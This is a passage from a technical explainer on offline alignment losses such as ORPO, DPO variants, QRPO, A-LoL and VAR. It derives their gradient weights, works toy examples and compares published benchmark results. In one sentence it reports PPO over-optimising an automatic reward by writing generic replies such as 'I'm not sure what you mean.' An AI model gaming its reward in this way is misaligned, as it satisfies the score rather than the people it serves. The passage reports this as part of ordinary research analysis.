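ORPO's first term imitates the preferred response, and its second raises the odds of that response relative to those of the rejected one. Training in one stage turns out to hurt performance. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) shows that the odds-ratio term already contains −log p_w, which may make the SFT term redundant. On Llama 3.1 8B, one-stage ORPO had a win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Running SFT first and then training on the odds-ratio term alone raised this to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%. Keeping the SFT term in the second stage gave only 13.4%.

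### Protecting the preferred response

An SFT term is the simplest protection against likelihood displacement. Adding −λ log π_θ(y_w|x) to the DPO loss increases the weight on the preferred response by λ and leaves the weight on the rejected response unchanged. In the example above, λ would have to be about 1.9 at β = 1 to stop C from falling below 0.200 (own calculation). However, the added weight never fades, so the policy keeps imitating the dataset's responses after it has learned to rank them. The ORPO result and the low scores that Im and colleagues report for DPO with an SFT term suggest that the harm can be large.

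DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues introduced in *Smaug* (2024), applies the extra push only when needed. It puts a penalty inside the DPO loss:

−log σ(m − βλ max(0, −Δ_w)).

The penalty is zero while the preferred response is at least as likely as under the reference policy. Once that response becomes less likely, its weight rises to 1 + λ times the size of the weight on the rejected response. In the example, λ = 5 would be just enough to hold C at 0.200 (own calculation).

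Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, give each log-ratio its own target:

−log σ(Δ_w − Δ_l) + (Δ_w − 1/(2β))² + (Δ_l + 1/(2β))².

The squared terms in Cal-DPO's loss push the probability of the preferred response above its reference probability and that of the rejected response below its own. In the Cal-DPO paper's training runs on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward of preferred responses kept rising with Cal-DPO but fell below zero with DPO.

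The targets are a convention, though. Xiao and colleagues call an implicit reward calibrated if Δ equals r/β, but under the exact formula for π*, Δ equals r/β − log Z(x). When only preference labels are available, they assign rewards of ½ and −½ to every pair, so narrow and strong preferences get the same targets. If every label favours C over A, Cal-DPO at β = 1 converges to probabilities of 0.37 for C and 0.27 for A, compared with 0.53 and 0.18 under π*. At β = 0.1, the target for C would require an impossible probability of about 30 (own calculation). Long responses have such small probabilities that their targets rarely require a probability above 1.

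### Using the size of the reward

A reward model can supply the information about strength that a preference label lacks. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, train the policy to reproduce a reward model's score differences:

(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m)².

For C against A, this loss is zero at the correct margin, which is 2. According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, RLHF gets a form of protection from its reward model, and this finite target restores it. The weights start in proportion to the reward gaps, so they are twice as large for "C preferred to A" as for "B preferred to A". Within each pair, the weights on the two responses are still equal and opposite, so the loss does not prevent displacement. The REBEL method uses the same regression.

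Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO), remove the need for a second response. In DPO, comparing two responses cancels Z(x). If Z(x) were known, the policy could instead fit βΔ to r(x, y) − β log Z(x) for each response on its own. As the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, Z(x) depends only on how their rewards are distributed. QRPO replaces the reward with one whose distribution is known in advance. The quantile reward q(x, y) is the share of reference responses whose reward is no higher than that of y. A response that beats or equals 90% of them gets 0.9. If rewards vary continuously, the quantiles of reference responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and

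Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

This value is the same for every prompt. The loss is then (q − β log Z − βΔ)².

At the start of training, a response becomes more likely only if its quantile exceeds β log Z. This threshold is 0.77 at β = 0.1 and 0.95 at β = 0.01, so only the top 23% of reference responses gain probability in the first case and the top 5% in the second. The rest lose probability by design. Matrenok and colleagues confirmed this on a dataset where preferred responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and rejected ones 0.45. At β = 0.1 the preferred responses became more likely, while at β = 0.01 and below both preferred and rejected responses became less likely.

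### Quantiles compared with exp(r/β)

Reward-weighted SFT needs the same Z(x), which is hard to estimate from ordinary rewards because a few very high rewards dominate the average. For normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Under those assumptions, a response's weight exceeds 1 only if its reward is at least five standard deviations above the mean, which happens about once in 3.5 million responses. If the weights used quantiles instead, the largest would be about 1/β, or 10 (own calculation).

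Much of that contrast comes from scale, because quantiles have a standard deviation of only 0.29. For normally distributed rewards with the same spread, about 7% of responses would have a weight above 1. Even so, estimating Z(x) with a standard error as small as Z(x) itself would take about 4,200 samples per prompt (own calculation). Knowing Z(x) exactly is therefore a real advantage, but a smaller one than the first figure suggests.

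In exchange, QRPO discards the size of the reward and keeps only its rank among reference responses, so a prompt whose responses range from useless to excellent yields the same quantiles as one whose responses are almost equally good. The ranks can also be coarse. The estimated quantile is either 0 or 1 when each prompt has only one reference response, as it did for the best models on one dataset. The formula for Z also fails when only a few rewards are possible. In the toy example, it gives 1.72 at β = 1, but the exact value is 2.04 (own calculation). Matrenok and colleagues provide a separate method for such cases. They also suggest applying a function f to the quantile to restore a chosen reward shape, which makes Z the integral of exp(f(t)/β).

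### The weights side by side

The table shows each gradient in the common form. For losses that contain −log σ(z), s stands for 1 − σ(z), which shrinks as the policy fits the pair. The last column gives the starting weights for C and A in the toy example, with β, λ and γ all equal to 1 (own calculation). Adjusting the learning rate can compensate for differences in overall scale, so the signs and relative sizes of the two weights matter more than their absolute sizes.

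| Method | Weight on preferred response | Weight on rejected response | Start: C, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted SFT | exp(r_w/β)/Z(x) | exp(r_l/β)/Z(x) | 2.65, 0.36 |
| DPO | βs | −βs | 0.50, −0.50 |
| IPO | (1 − 2m)/β | −(1 − 2m)/β | 1.00, −1.00 |
| KTO | λ_D βσ(u_w)σ(−u_w) | −λ_U βσ(u_l)σ(−u_l) | 0.25, −0.25 |
| SimPO | βs/n_w | −βs/n_l | 0.87, −0.87 |
| ORPO | [1 + λs/(1 − p_w)]/n_w | −λs/[(1 − p_l)n_l] | 2.00, −1.60 |
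| DPO with an SFT term | βs + λ | −βs | 1.50, −0.50 |
| DPO-Positive | βs, or (1 + λ)βs if Δ_w < 0 | −βs | 0.50, −0.50 |
| Cal-DPO | s + 1/β − 2Δ_w | −(s + 1/β + 2Δ_l) | 1.50, −1.50 |
| Reward distillation | 2β(r_w − r_l − m) | −2β(r_w − r_l − m) | 4.00, −4.00 |
| QRPO | 2β(q_w − β log Z − βΔ_w) | 2β(q_l − β log Z − βΔ_l) | 0.58, −0.42 |

Reward-weighted SFT is the only method without negative weights. In IPO, Cal-DPO, distillation and QRPO, the weights change sign when training has overshot the target. SimPO's weights are equal in the toy example only because the responses have the same length. If the preferred response had 100 tokens and the rejected one 400, the preferred response would have four times the weight.

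### How much survives equal tuning?

Most of these methods were introduced with results that beat DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained eight methods with the same two-stage procedure and tuned each separately, usually over at least six values of β and up to four learning rates. ORPO originally had no β, so they added one. The eight included three methods not discussed above, APO-Zero, NCA and ASFT. Like Cal-DPO, these push the score of each response towards a high or low value separately. Gorbatovski and colleagues call such methods pointwise, and call losses that use only the difference between two scores pairwise.

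| Method | Type | Summaries, Llama 3B: win rate | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B: win rate | Mathematics, Qwen 14B: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 35.6% | 2.6% | 24.0% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2% | 19.0% | 32.8% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4% | 19.1% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6% | 21.5% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2% | 20.9% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6% | 17.3% | 30.8% |
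| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8% | 15.1% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4% | 15.2% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2% | 13.5% | 30.8% |

All the methods improve greatly on SFT and differ much less from one another. They perform about the same on summaries, except for ASFT. The four pairwise methods are within 2.5 points of each other on Arena-Hard, with confidence intervals of about two points on either side. The gap between pairwise and pointwise methods is more consistent. In the table, every pairwise method beats every pointwise one on both Arena-Hard and mathematics. The same pattern held for Mistral 7B, but it was unclear for the smaller Llama model on general instructions and for Qwen 7B on mathematics.

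Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity. A pairwise loss doesn't change if both scores for a prompt rise by the same amount, while a pointwise loss also trains the model to correct the overall level of the scores. Experiments with tiny networks and artificial data support this explanation, but it remains a hypothesis. QRPO's results limit how far the explanation can apply, because QRPO also treats each response separately and did well against DPO. It may have done well because quantiles already put the rewards for every prompt on the same scale.

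Several published advantages shrink or reverse when the methods are tuned differently. Meng and colleagues reported that SimPO beat DPO by 7.5 points on Arena-Hard with Llama-3-Base. With Gorbatovski and colleagues' Llama 8B model, the lead was 2.5 points, and on mathematics with Qwen 14B, SimPO scored lower than DPO. The setups differ in more than tuning, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much tuning matters.

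Studies disagree more clearly about KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that replacing DPO with KTO raised a model's score on grade-school mathematics problems from 40.0% to 53.5%. KTO still reached 50.0% when trained on only one response from each pair. They mostly trained every method with DPO's default learning rate, although they recommend a rate two to ten times higher for KTO. Meng and colleagues tuned each method and found that KTO scored 2.0 to 7.2 points below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four of their settings. The benchmarks measure different abilities, so both results may be right, but KTO has no general advantage on paired data. The evidence for KTO is stronger when labels are unpaired or unbalanced. With Llama-7B, it still beat DPO after Ethayarajh and colleagues had discarded up to 90% of the desirable responses.

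Default settings are a poor substitute for tuning. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' search, the best β for DPO was 0.003 for Llama 8B on general instructions and 0.1 for Qwen 7B on mathematics. Adding β to ASFT and tuning it raised the method's win rate on summaries by 43 points, more than the gap between the best and worst tuned methods.

For methods that use reward scores, the main evidence comes from Matrenok and colleagues, who developed QRPO and trained 225 models with each of four methods. On AlpacaEval 2, QRPO's length-controlled win rate was 2.9 and 10.4 points above DPO's on two datasets with Llama 8B, and 2.3 and 0.0 points above it with Mistral 7B. REBEL, which uses the exact reward gaps, was level with DPO in one of the four settings and behind it in the other three, so using the size of the reward does not by itself explain QRPO's lead. REBEL and QRPO favoured longer responses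 less than DPO and SimPO did, which the researchers attribute to a reward model designed to resist that bias.

Another experiment used programming problems, where the reward is the share of test cases that a solution passes. The starting model passed 20.9% of test cases on average. DPO raised this to 30.2% and QRPO to 32.7%. Plain SFT on correct solutions, which amounts to reward-weighted SFT with weights of 0 and 1, lowered the starting model's score to 18.8%.

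## How does Advantage-Leftover Lunch weight its training data?

Advantage-Leftover Lunch (A-LoL) trains on single responses with rewards, as reward-weighted SFT does. In *Leftover Lunch* (2023, published at ICLR 2024), Baheti, Lu and colleagues derived it from the policy gradient rather than from the formula for π*. A-LoL discards every response whose reward is no higher than the reference policy's expected reward for the prompt. It weights the rest by how far their rewards exceed that expected reward.

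### From the policy gradient to a weighted loss

Many reinforcement-learning methods for text treat each token as a separate action. A-LoL treats the whole response as one action, so it needs only one reward per response. Its objective is the average reward, E_{y∼π_θ}[r(x, y)], with no KL penalty. The gradient of this average is Σ_y r(x, y) ∇π_θ(y|x), and ∇π_θ equals π_θ ∇log π_θ. Multiplying and dividing by π_ref turns the sum into an average over the reference policy's responses:

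E_{y∼π_ref}[r(x, y) (π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ∇log π_θ(y|x)].

The ratio is an importance weight, as in PPO. Training with this gradient is called Reward LoL, or R-LoL. A-LoL replaces the reward with the advantage,

A(x, y) = r(x, y) − V(x),

where V(x) is the frozen reference policy's expected reward for the prompt. The current policy's expected reward would be the usual choice, but it changes at every step and would need constant re-estimation.

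Subtracting V(x) leaves the exact gradient unchanged, because the probabilities add up to one and so their gradients sum to zero. With the toy example's advantages of −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3, the first step is the same as for the RLHF objective (own calculation).

The derivation holds only if the responses come from π_ref. A-LoL first runs SFT on the dataset to obtain π_ref, then treats the dataset's responses as if π_ref had written them. This was a loose approximation in the main experiment, where a 52-billion-parameter model had written the responses and π_ref had 7 billion parameters. On test prompts, the dataset's preferred responses had an average reward of 50.3, compared with 44.7 for π_ref's own responses.

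### The value estimate and the discarded data

To estimate V(x), Baheti and colleagues add a small network on top of the frozen reference policy. The network takes the policy's internal representation of the prompt as input and predicts a reward. To train it, they sample one response from the reference policy for each validation prompt and score it with the reward model. The main experiment had only 280 validation prompts, so this step took about ten minutes. The choice of which of about 143,000 training responses to keep therefore depended on just 280 noisy scores.

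The full algorithm has four steps:

1. Run SFT on the dataset, freeze the result as π_ref, and start π_θ as a copy of it.
2. Train the value network on the rewards of the reference policy's responses to the validation prompts.
3. Calculate the advantage of every training response and discard those that are not positive.
4. Sample from the remaining responses in proportion to their advantages. Multiply the gradient of each log-probability by the advantage and the ratio, with the ratio limited to a fixed range. Continue until the reward on validation prompts stops rising.

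Step 4 uses the advantage both to sample responses and to weight their gradients, so a response's influence grows with the square of its advantage. C's advantage is 4.3 times B's, so each copy of C has 19 times the influence of a copy of B (own calculation).

If response A is discarded, the pushes on B and C still make it less likely, but the first push on its logit is halved, from −0.35 to −0.175 with uniform sampling (own calculation). Baheti and colleagues discard such responses because training on them may not help the policy improve on π_ref. In their tests, discarding these responses and sampling by advantage each raised the reward.

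Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, give a stronger reason to drop negative advantages. Negative weights are safe with an exact ratio, because training pushes a bad response down less and less as the response becomes unlikely. If the ratio has a lower limit above zero, this push never fades and the model must eventually degenerate. A-LoL's lower limit is 0.1, so it could not safely keep negative advantages over a long training run.

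A result from code generation fits this warning. In *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026) trained six models on a fixed set of correct and incorrect programs, with negative advantages and no ratio. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, went from solving none of the problems in a basic Python test to solving 48% after four passes, then back to none after seven. By the tenth pass, five of the six models solved 11% or less. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the negative weights, because the learning rate also mattered. Low rates avoided collapse but brought little improvement.

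Discarding bad responses also has drawbacks. Le Roux and colleagues point out that hard problems may yield few good responses, and that training only on good responses keeps the policy closer to its data. Their method gives good responses full weight and multiplies the weight of bad ones by a ratio limited to between 0 and 1. It outperformed DPO and PPO on grade-school mathematics with Llama 3 8B.

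### Limiting the ratio

The ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small changes compound. If every token becomes 2% more likely, the ratio reaches 7 for a response of 100 tokens and more than 2,700 for one of 400 (own calculation). Baheti and colleagues therefore clip the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with ε = 0.9. When they removed the clipping, the loss soon stopped being a valid number and the model degenerated. A narrower range, with ε = 0.2, did slightly worse.

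Unlike PPO, A-LoL keeps raising the probability of a good response after its ratio passes the upper limit, using 1.9 as the ratio. Baheti and colleagues write that clipping discourages large changes from the reference policy, but it only limits the size of each update and doesn't cap the policy's total movement.

Advantage-Leftover Lunch reports that the policy moved so far that the ratio was above 1.9 for 66% of responses and below 0.1 for 23%. The correction was therefore clipped to either 1.9 or 0.1 for 89% of responses (own calculation). Good responses that had become likely counted up to 19 times as much as equally good ones that had become unlikely. Le Roux and colleagues warn that weighting good responses by this ratio slows learning for those the model rarely gives.

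A fixed range works poorly for whole responses because it clips long ones more often than short ones. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025), a later paper on online training, shows that the logarithm of the ratio is roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation that grows as the square root of the response's length. If the standard deviation for one token is 0.1 and the mean is zero, A-LoL's range would clip about 10% of 25-token responses and 50% of 400-token ones (own calculation). To correct this, the paper widens the range with the square root of the length.

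*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead takes the geometric mean of the token ratios and lets it fall to 0.0003 below 1 or rise to 0.0004 above 1. For a response of 100 tokens, the full ratio can therefore rise by only 4% before training stops pushing it up (own calculation). Such a tight limit works because online training regularly replaces the old policy against which the ratio is measured. A-LoL never updates its reference policy, so its ratio drifts much further.

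The importance ratio may not be worth this trouble. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested its two roles in GRPO separately on arithmetic puzzles. Removing the correction hardly affected stability, but removing the clipping, which stops an update once the ratio has moved too far, usually made training unstable. A-LoL keeps the correction but lacks this clipping, which it can do without because its weights are never negative. The settings differ, though, since Zhang and colleagues made two updates per batch of fresh responses, while A-LoL makes thousands on fixed data.

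### The variants

Baheti and colleagues tested several versions, along with weighted behaviour cloning, an earlier method that multiplies the SFT loss by the reward:

| Method | What multiplies ∇log π_θ |
|---|---|
| Weighted behaviour cloning | Reward |
| R-LoL | Reward × clipped ratio for the response |
| A-LoL | Advantage × clipped ratio for the response |
| A-LoL, reference-free | Advantage |
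| A-LoL sequence | Advantage × a separate clipped ratio for each token |
| A-LoL KL | Advantage, with a penalty in place of the ratio |

Despite its name, A-LoL sequence is the version with a separate ratio for each token. Only 24% of these ratios fell outside the clipping range, so clipping removed less information.

The KL version has the gradient

A(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y|x) − β ∇log [π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

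The reference policy is frozen, so ∇log [π_θ/π_ref] equals ∇log π_θ, and the whole expression as printed equals (A − β) ∇log π_θ. The second term therefore subtracts the same constant from every advantage, which gives a negative weight to any response whose advantage is below β (own calculation). This is not the gradient of a KL penalty, which would multiply ∇log π_θ by the log-ratio and average over the policy's own responses. The paper's code, *LoL RL*, sets ε to zero for this version, which fixes the ratio at 1, so the ratio would not shrink and weaken the negative updates.

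### Linear and exponential weights

Both A-LoL and the exponential weights of reward-weighted SFT favour high rewards, but they lead to different policies. The table shows where training ends in the toy example if each response has its own logit and the data come from π_ref (own calculation):

| Training | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights, β = 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| Reward as the weight | 0 | 0.429 | 0.571 |
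| Advantage as the weight | 0 | 0.257 | 0.743 |
| Advantage, sampled by advantage | 0 | 0.074 | 0.926 |
| The same, with the clipped ratio | 0 | 0.004 | 0.996 |

The ratio sharpens the policy because it gives more weight to responses that have already become more likely. A-LoL has no setting like β to control how sharp the final policy is, and doubling every reward would leave its relative weights unchanged.

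Linear weights are less sensitive to extreme scores than exponential weights, so a single mistaken reward does less damage. A response 10 points above expectation counts 10 times as much as one that is 1 point above, or 100 times as much with A-LoL's sampling. With exponential weights at β = 1, it would count about 8,100 times as much (own calculation). But A-LoL is more sensitive to errors around zero, where a slightly too high value estimate removes a response from training, along with its prompt if the dataset has no other response to it.

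### The helpful-and-harmless experiment

The main experiment, from 2023, used conversations with an assistant in which people had marked one of two responses as better. Baheti and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with 12 methods and three random seeds each. DPO and two related methods used both responses, while the other offline methods used only the preferred one. A-LoL discarded about 33% of these preferred responses. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters supplied the training rewards, and a larger one scored responses to about 8,200 test prompts. In the table, the figure after ± is the spread across seeds, and diversity is the share of three-word sequences that are distinct:

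| Method | Mean reward | Average length | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 44.7 | 51.1 | 0.404 |
| SFT | 51.9 ± 0.5 | 43.3 | 0.552 |
| PPO | 48.0 ± 0.2 | 16.9 | 0.546 |
| DPO | 58.6 ± 0.8 | 66.7 | 0.503 |
| Weighted behaviour cloning | 54.8 ± 0.4 | 42.7 | 0.622 |
| R-LoL | 55.1 ± 0.6 | 38.6 | 0.640 |
| A-LoL, reference-free | 56.4 ± 0.6 | 40.7 | 0.651 |
| A-LoL | 57.3 ± 0.3 | 42.3 | 0.657 |
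| A-LoL sequence | 57.6 ± 0.5 | 40.1 | 0.727 |
| A-LoL KL | 57.9 ± 0.3 | 44.0 | 0.639 |

Most of A-LoL's gain over SFT comes from its simplest parts. Weighting by reward adds 2.9 points, and using the advantage and discarding data adds another 1.6. The whole-response ratio adds 0.9, which is a small difference for a comparison with three seeds.

DPO had the highest mean reward, but its responses were more than 50% longer than A-LoL's and less varied. Some repeated the same few sentences until they reached the length limit. DPO's validation reward also varied more between seeds, perhaps partly because Baheti and colleagues used one learning rate for all the offline methods. PPO produced very short responses that scored well for safety and poorly for helpfulness, and it took about six times as long to train as the offline methods.

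The KL version had the best test reward of the four A-LoL versions, but its validation reward fell towards the end of training. Baheti and colleagues say this happened because training had begun to minimise the penalty instead of the policy-gradient loss. Negative weights on low-advantage responses would produce this effect. The test used the best checkpoint from each run, so the test reward does not reflect the late drop. In another of their experiments, on commonsense reasoning, the KL version degenerated completely.

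Human judges compared the best methods with the preferred responses in the test set:

| Method | Helpfulness: win / lose | Safety: win / lose |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.8% / 42.8% | 53.5% / 30.2% |
| A-LoL | 53.5% / 30.7% | 46.7% / 24.4% |
| A-LoL sequence | 49.3% / 38.1% | 63.3% / 14.3% |
| A-LoL KL | 48.9% / 34.3% | 53.5% / 23.3% |

All three versions of A-LoL lost less often than DPO on both safety and helpfulness, although DPO had the highest reward. GPT-4's judgements also favoured A-LoL. But each safety figure is based on fewer than 50 comparisons, and the standard errors are about seven percentage points for safety and four for helpfulness (own calculation). The ratings suggest that A-LoL was at least as good as DPO here, but they don't establish a ranking.

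The discarded data supports filtering. Among the 50 preferred responses with the lowest advantages, Baheti and colleagues found 26 that contained offensive statements or malicious advice. People had marked these as the better of two responses, but both may have been bad, and plain SFT would train the model to imitate the preferred one. However, the 50 worst cases are weak evidence about the rest of the roughly 46,000 discarded responses, many of which may have had rewards only slightly below an uncertain value estimate.

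### Learning from downvoted replies

A-LoL's name refers to the useful data left over after filtering. To test how much a model can learn from poor data, Baheti and colleagues trained one small dialogue model on about 88,000 upvoted Reddit replies and another on about 87,000 downvoted ones. The reward was the sum of five automatic scores, each between 0 and 1, for fluency, safety, engagement, likely upvotes and varied vocabulary. A-LoL discarded 36% of the upvoted replies and 48% of the downvoted ones.

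| Method | Trained on upvoted replies | Trained on downvoted replies |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 2.93 | 2.87 |
| Weighted behaviour cloning | 2.97 | 2.93 |
| A-LoL | 3.15 | 3.14 |
| A-LoL sequence | 3.28 | 3.18 |

With A-LoL, the model trained on downvoted replies scored almost as well as the one trained on upvoted replies. This was a fairly easy test, because the two reference policies were only 0.06 apart to begin with. With A-LoL sequence, the gap grew to 0.10. The same five scores were used for training and testing, and there were no human ratings, so the results can't rule out over-optimisation. PPO did over-optimise the reward, scoring 3.06 with both datasets, more than either reference policy, by writing generic replies such as "I'm not sure what you mean."

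### Two criticisms from the VAR paper

A-LoL's gradient formula can give even a preferred response a negative weight, because the response's advantage can be negative, but the published algorithm discards such responses before training. Among the published versions, only A-LoL KL can still produce negative weights, because subtracting β can turn a small positive advantage negative. Du and colleagues' objection that A-LoL can assign negative weights, which would make the loss unbounded, therefore applies only to that published version.

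Du and colleagues also argue that clipping makes A-LoL treat similar rewards alike. In their example, two responses have rewards of 100 and 99. If the ratio stays close to 1, the weights are also about 100 to 99, and the policy gives the two responses almost equal probability. Exponential weights at β = 1 would give the better one 73%. But their example uses R-LoL, which weights by reward, and they treat the switch to advantages as a minor difference. If the expected reward is 98.5, the advantages are 1.5 and 0.5, so weighting by advantage gives the better response 75%, and sampling by advantage as well gives it 90%. The objection is somewhat stronger when both responses are far above expectation. With an expected reward of 90, the advantages are 10 and 9, and the better response gets only 53%, or 55% with A-LoL's sampling (own calculation).

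Even for R-LoL, the result depends on a narrow clipping range. With the actual range of 0.1 to 1.9, if two responses start out equally likely, the ratio compounds the small difference in their rewards, and R-LoL would eventually give the better response a 95% probability (own calculation).

A-LoL does not reach the RLHF optimum, π*, mainly because its objective has no KL penalty, although Du and colleagues attribute this to clipping. In practice, the stopping rule limits how far the policy moves, but it uses the same reward model as training, so it can't detect over-optimisation.

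## How does Variational Alignment with Re-weighting compute its weights?

Variational Alignment with Re-weighting (VAR) targets π*, the policy that A-LoL misses, by using the exponential weights that follow from minimising the forward KL. Du, Li and colleagues introduced the method in *Simplify RLHF as Reward-Weighted SFT* in February 2025 and published a revised version of the paper, *RLHF in an SFT Way*, in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

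A reward model gives the numerator of the weight exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x), but the partition function Z(x) is hard to compute. AWR leaves it out, and QRPO replaces the reward with a quantile so that Z(x) has a known value. VAR estimates Z(x) from responses already in the training batch, most of which answer other prompts. This avoids sampling, but the estimate as printed has serious problems.

### The algorithm

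VAR trains on prompts with one response each. The algorithm works on micro-batches, small groups of B examples that the hardware processes together. Du and colleagues use B = 8 in their main experiments.

1. Before training, shuffle the data and split them into fixed micro-batches.
2. Score every response in a micro-batch against every prompt in it, and save the scores. With B = 8 this makes 64 scores, of which 8 are for genuine pairs and 56 for a response set against someone else's prompt.
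3. During training, run the frozen reference policy to obtain the probability π_ref(y_j|x_i) of each response y_j after each prompt x_i.
4. Estimate the partition function for each prompt by adding up the batch:

   Ẑ(x_i) = Σ_j π_ref(y_j|x_i) exp(r(x_i, y_j)/β).

5. Compute the weight of each genuine pair from its reward and Ẑ(x_i), multiply the ordinary SFT loss by it, and update the policy.

Scoring the mismatched pairs means that all the rewards in Ẑ(x_i) are for the same prompt, so a constant added to that prompt's rewards still cancels, as it does with the exact Z(x). But the reward model then has to score responses written for other prompts. Reward models are trained on comparisons between responses to one prompt, which does little to make them accurate on mismatched pairs.

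If the code follows the algorithm literally, the reference policy also has to process all 64 combinations. Du and colleagues describe the extra work as a single forward pass and report that an epoch on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model took about 37 minutes with VAR and 28 with SFT. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so one reference pass per response would add about 9 minutes to the SFT time, and eight would add about 75 (own calculation). The measured difference was about 9 minutes, which hints that the code does less than the printed algorithm requires. This evidence is weak, because the same rule doesn't explain why DPO took only 32 minutes in the same test despite training on two responses per prompt.

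### A partition function with almost everything left out

The estimate starts from a valid formula. If responses come from some distribution q, the average of

[π_ref(y_j|x_i)/q(y_j)] exp(r(x_i, y_j)/β)

is an unbiased estimate of Z(x_i). Du and colleagues assume that q is uniform and set q(y_j) to 1/B, which cancels the 1/B in the average and leaves the plain sum in step 4. But 1/B is the chance of picking a response from the eight in the batch. The formula needs the chance that the response would be in the batch at all, which is far smaller for any text of ordinary length.

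The sum computes the partition function over only the responses in the batch. In the toy example, a batch with one copy each of A, B and C, all scored for the same prompt, gives exactly Z, which is 2.793 at β = 1. For real text, however, eight responses are a negligible part of what the model could write. If all rewards are zero, the true Z(x) is 1, but the estimate Ẑ(x) is only the total reference probability of the eight responses. That total is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ if the most likely response has a log-probability of −40 and the rest are much less likely (own calculation).

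An error of that size would matter little if it were the same for every example, since the learning rate could absorb it. It is not the same, because the prompt's own response usually dominates the sum. Suppose that this response has a log-probability of −40 and the next likeliest response in the batch, written for another prompt, has one of −150. The second would have to earn 110β more reward than the first to contribute equally (own calculation). A reply to a different question will normally earn less. So the sum is very nearly

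Ẑ(x) ≈ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

and dividing exp(r(x, y)/β) by it leaves 1/π_ref(y|x). If the estimate averages over the batch instead of adding it up, the result is B/π_ref(y|x). The reward has disappeared from the weight in both cases.

With B = 8 and averaging, a training response with a log-probability of −40 would get a weight of about 2 × 10¹⁸, and one with a log-probability of −150 would get about 10⁶⁶, if each dominates its own sum. The second would count about 6 × 10⁴⁷ times as much as the first, however bad it was (own calculation from the printed formula). Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, in practice this would favour long responses and unusual ones.

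No one could train a model with these weights, because ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds e⁻¹⁵⁰ to zero and can't represent a number as large as 10⁶⁶. Working code must therefore differ from this formula, perhaps by averaging log-probabilities over tokens or by using the other weight that the paper gives.

### Two formulas for the weight

The derivation ends with the weight exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x). The final loss and the algorithm in the February 2025 version multiply this weight by π_ref(y|x). Du and colleagues also print the weight both with and without this factor in the later version.

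When responses are sampled from the reference policy, only the version without π_ref is correct. Sampling already makes likely responses more common, so the extra factor counts their likelihood twice. Including π_ref would be correct if every possible response appeared equally often. Du and colleagues assume this in their proof that the loss leads to π*, where they replace the average over the training data with an unweighted sum over all responses.

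The toy example shows what is at stake. The table gives the policy that each weight leads to at β = 1 when the data come from π_ref and each response has its own logit (own calculation):

| Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(r)/Z, exact Z | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| π_ref exp(r)/Z, exact Z | 0.316 | 0.310 | 0.374 |
| exp(r)/Ẑ, own response dominates | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| π_ref exp(r)/Ẑ, own response dominates | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |

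In the third row, the policy moves towards giving all responses equally often. In the last row, the numerator and the estimate are almost equal, so every weight is close to 1, VAR becomes plain SFT, and the policy stays at the reference policy.

With the factor included, the weight is a softmax over the responses in the batch. Each response y_j gets a score of log π_ref(y_j|x_i) + r(x_i, y_j)/β, and the weight is the share belonging to the prompt's own response. This weight lies between 0 and 1, and code can compute it in logarithms without overflow, so this version more plausibly matches what the experiments did. But the softmax compares a genuine answer with replies to other questions, so even a mediocre answer can easily get a high weight. Lowering β, which should make training more selective, would usually push the weights closer to 1.

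The weight can also be close to 0 for a reason unrelated to the response's quality. For example, the training response with a log-probability of −150 might share a batch with a short reply to another prompt. That reply could be so short that its log-probability after this prompt is still −80. It would then outweigh the longer response by a factor of e⁷⁰, and the longer response would effectively be dropped from training unless its reward were about 70β higher (own calculation). The outcome depends on which responses the shuffle put together, and since the micro-batches are fixed in advance, a second epoch would repeat it.

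How much rewards can offset such gaps depends on β, which Du and colleagues do not report. The five answers they show to a question about a car's fuel tank have scores ranging from 28.6 to 60.8. This 32-point spread is too small to offset a gap of 70 at β = 1 but would be more than enough at β = 0.1.

### Would a correction rescue the estimate?

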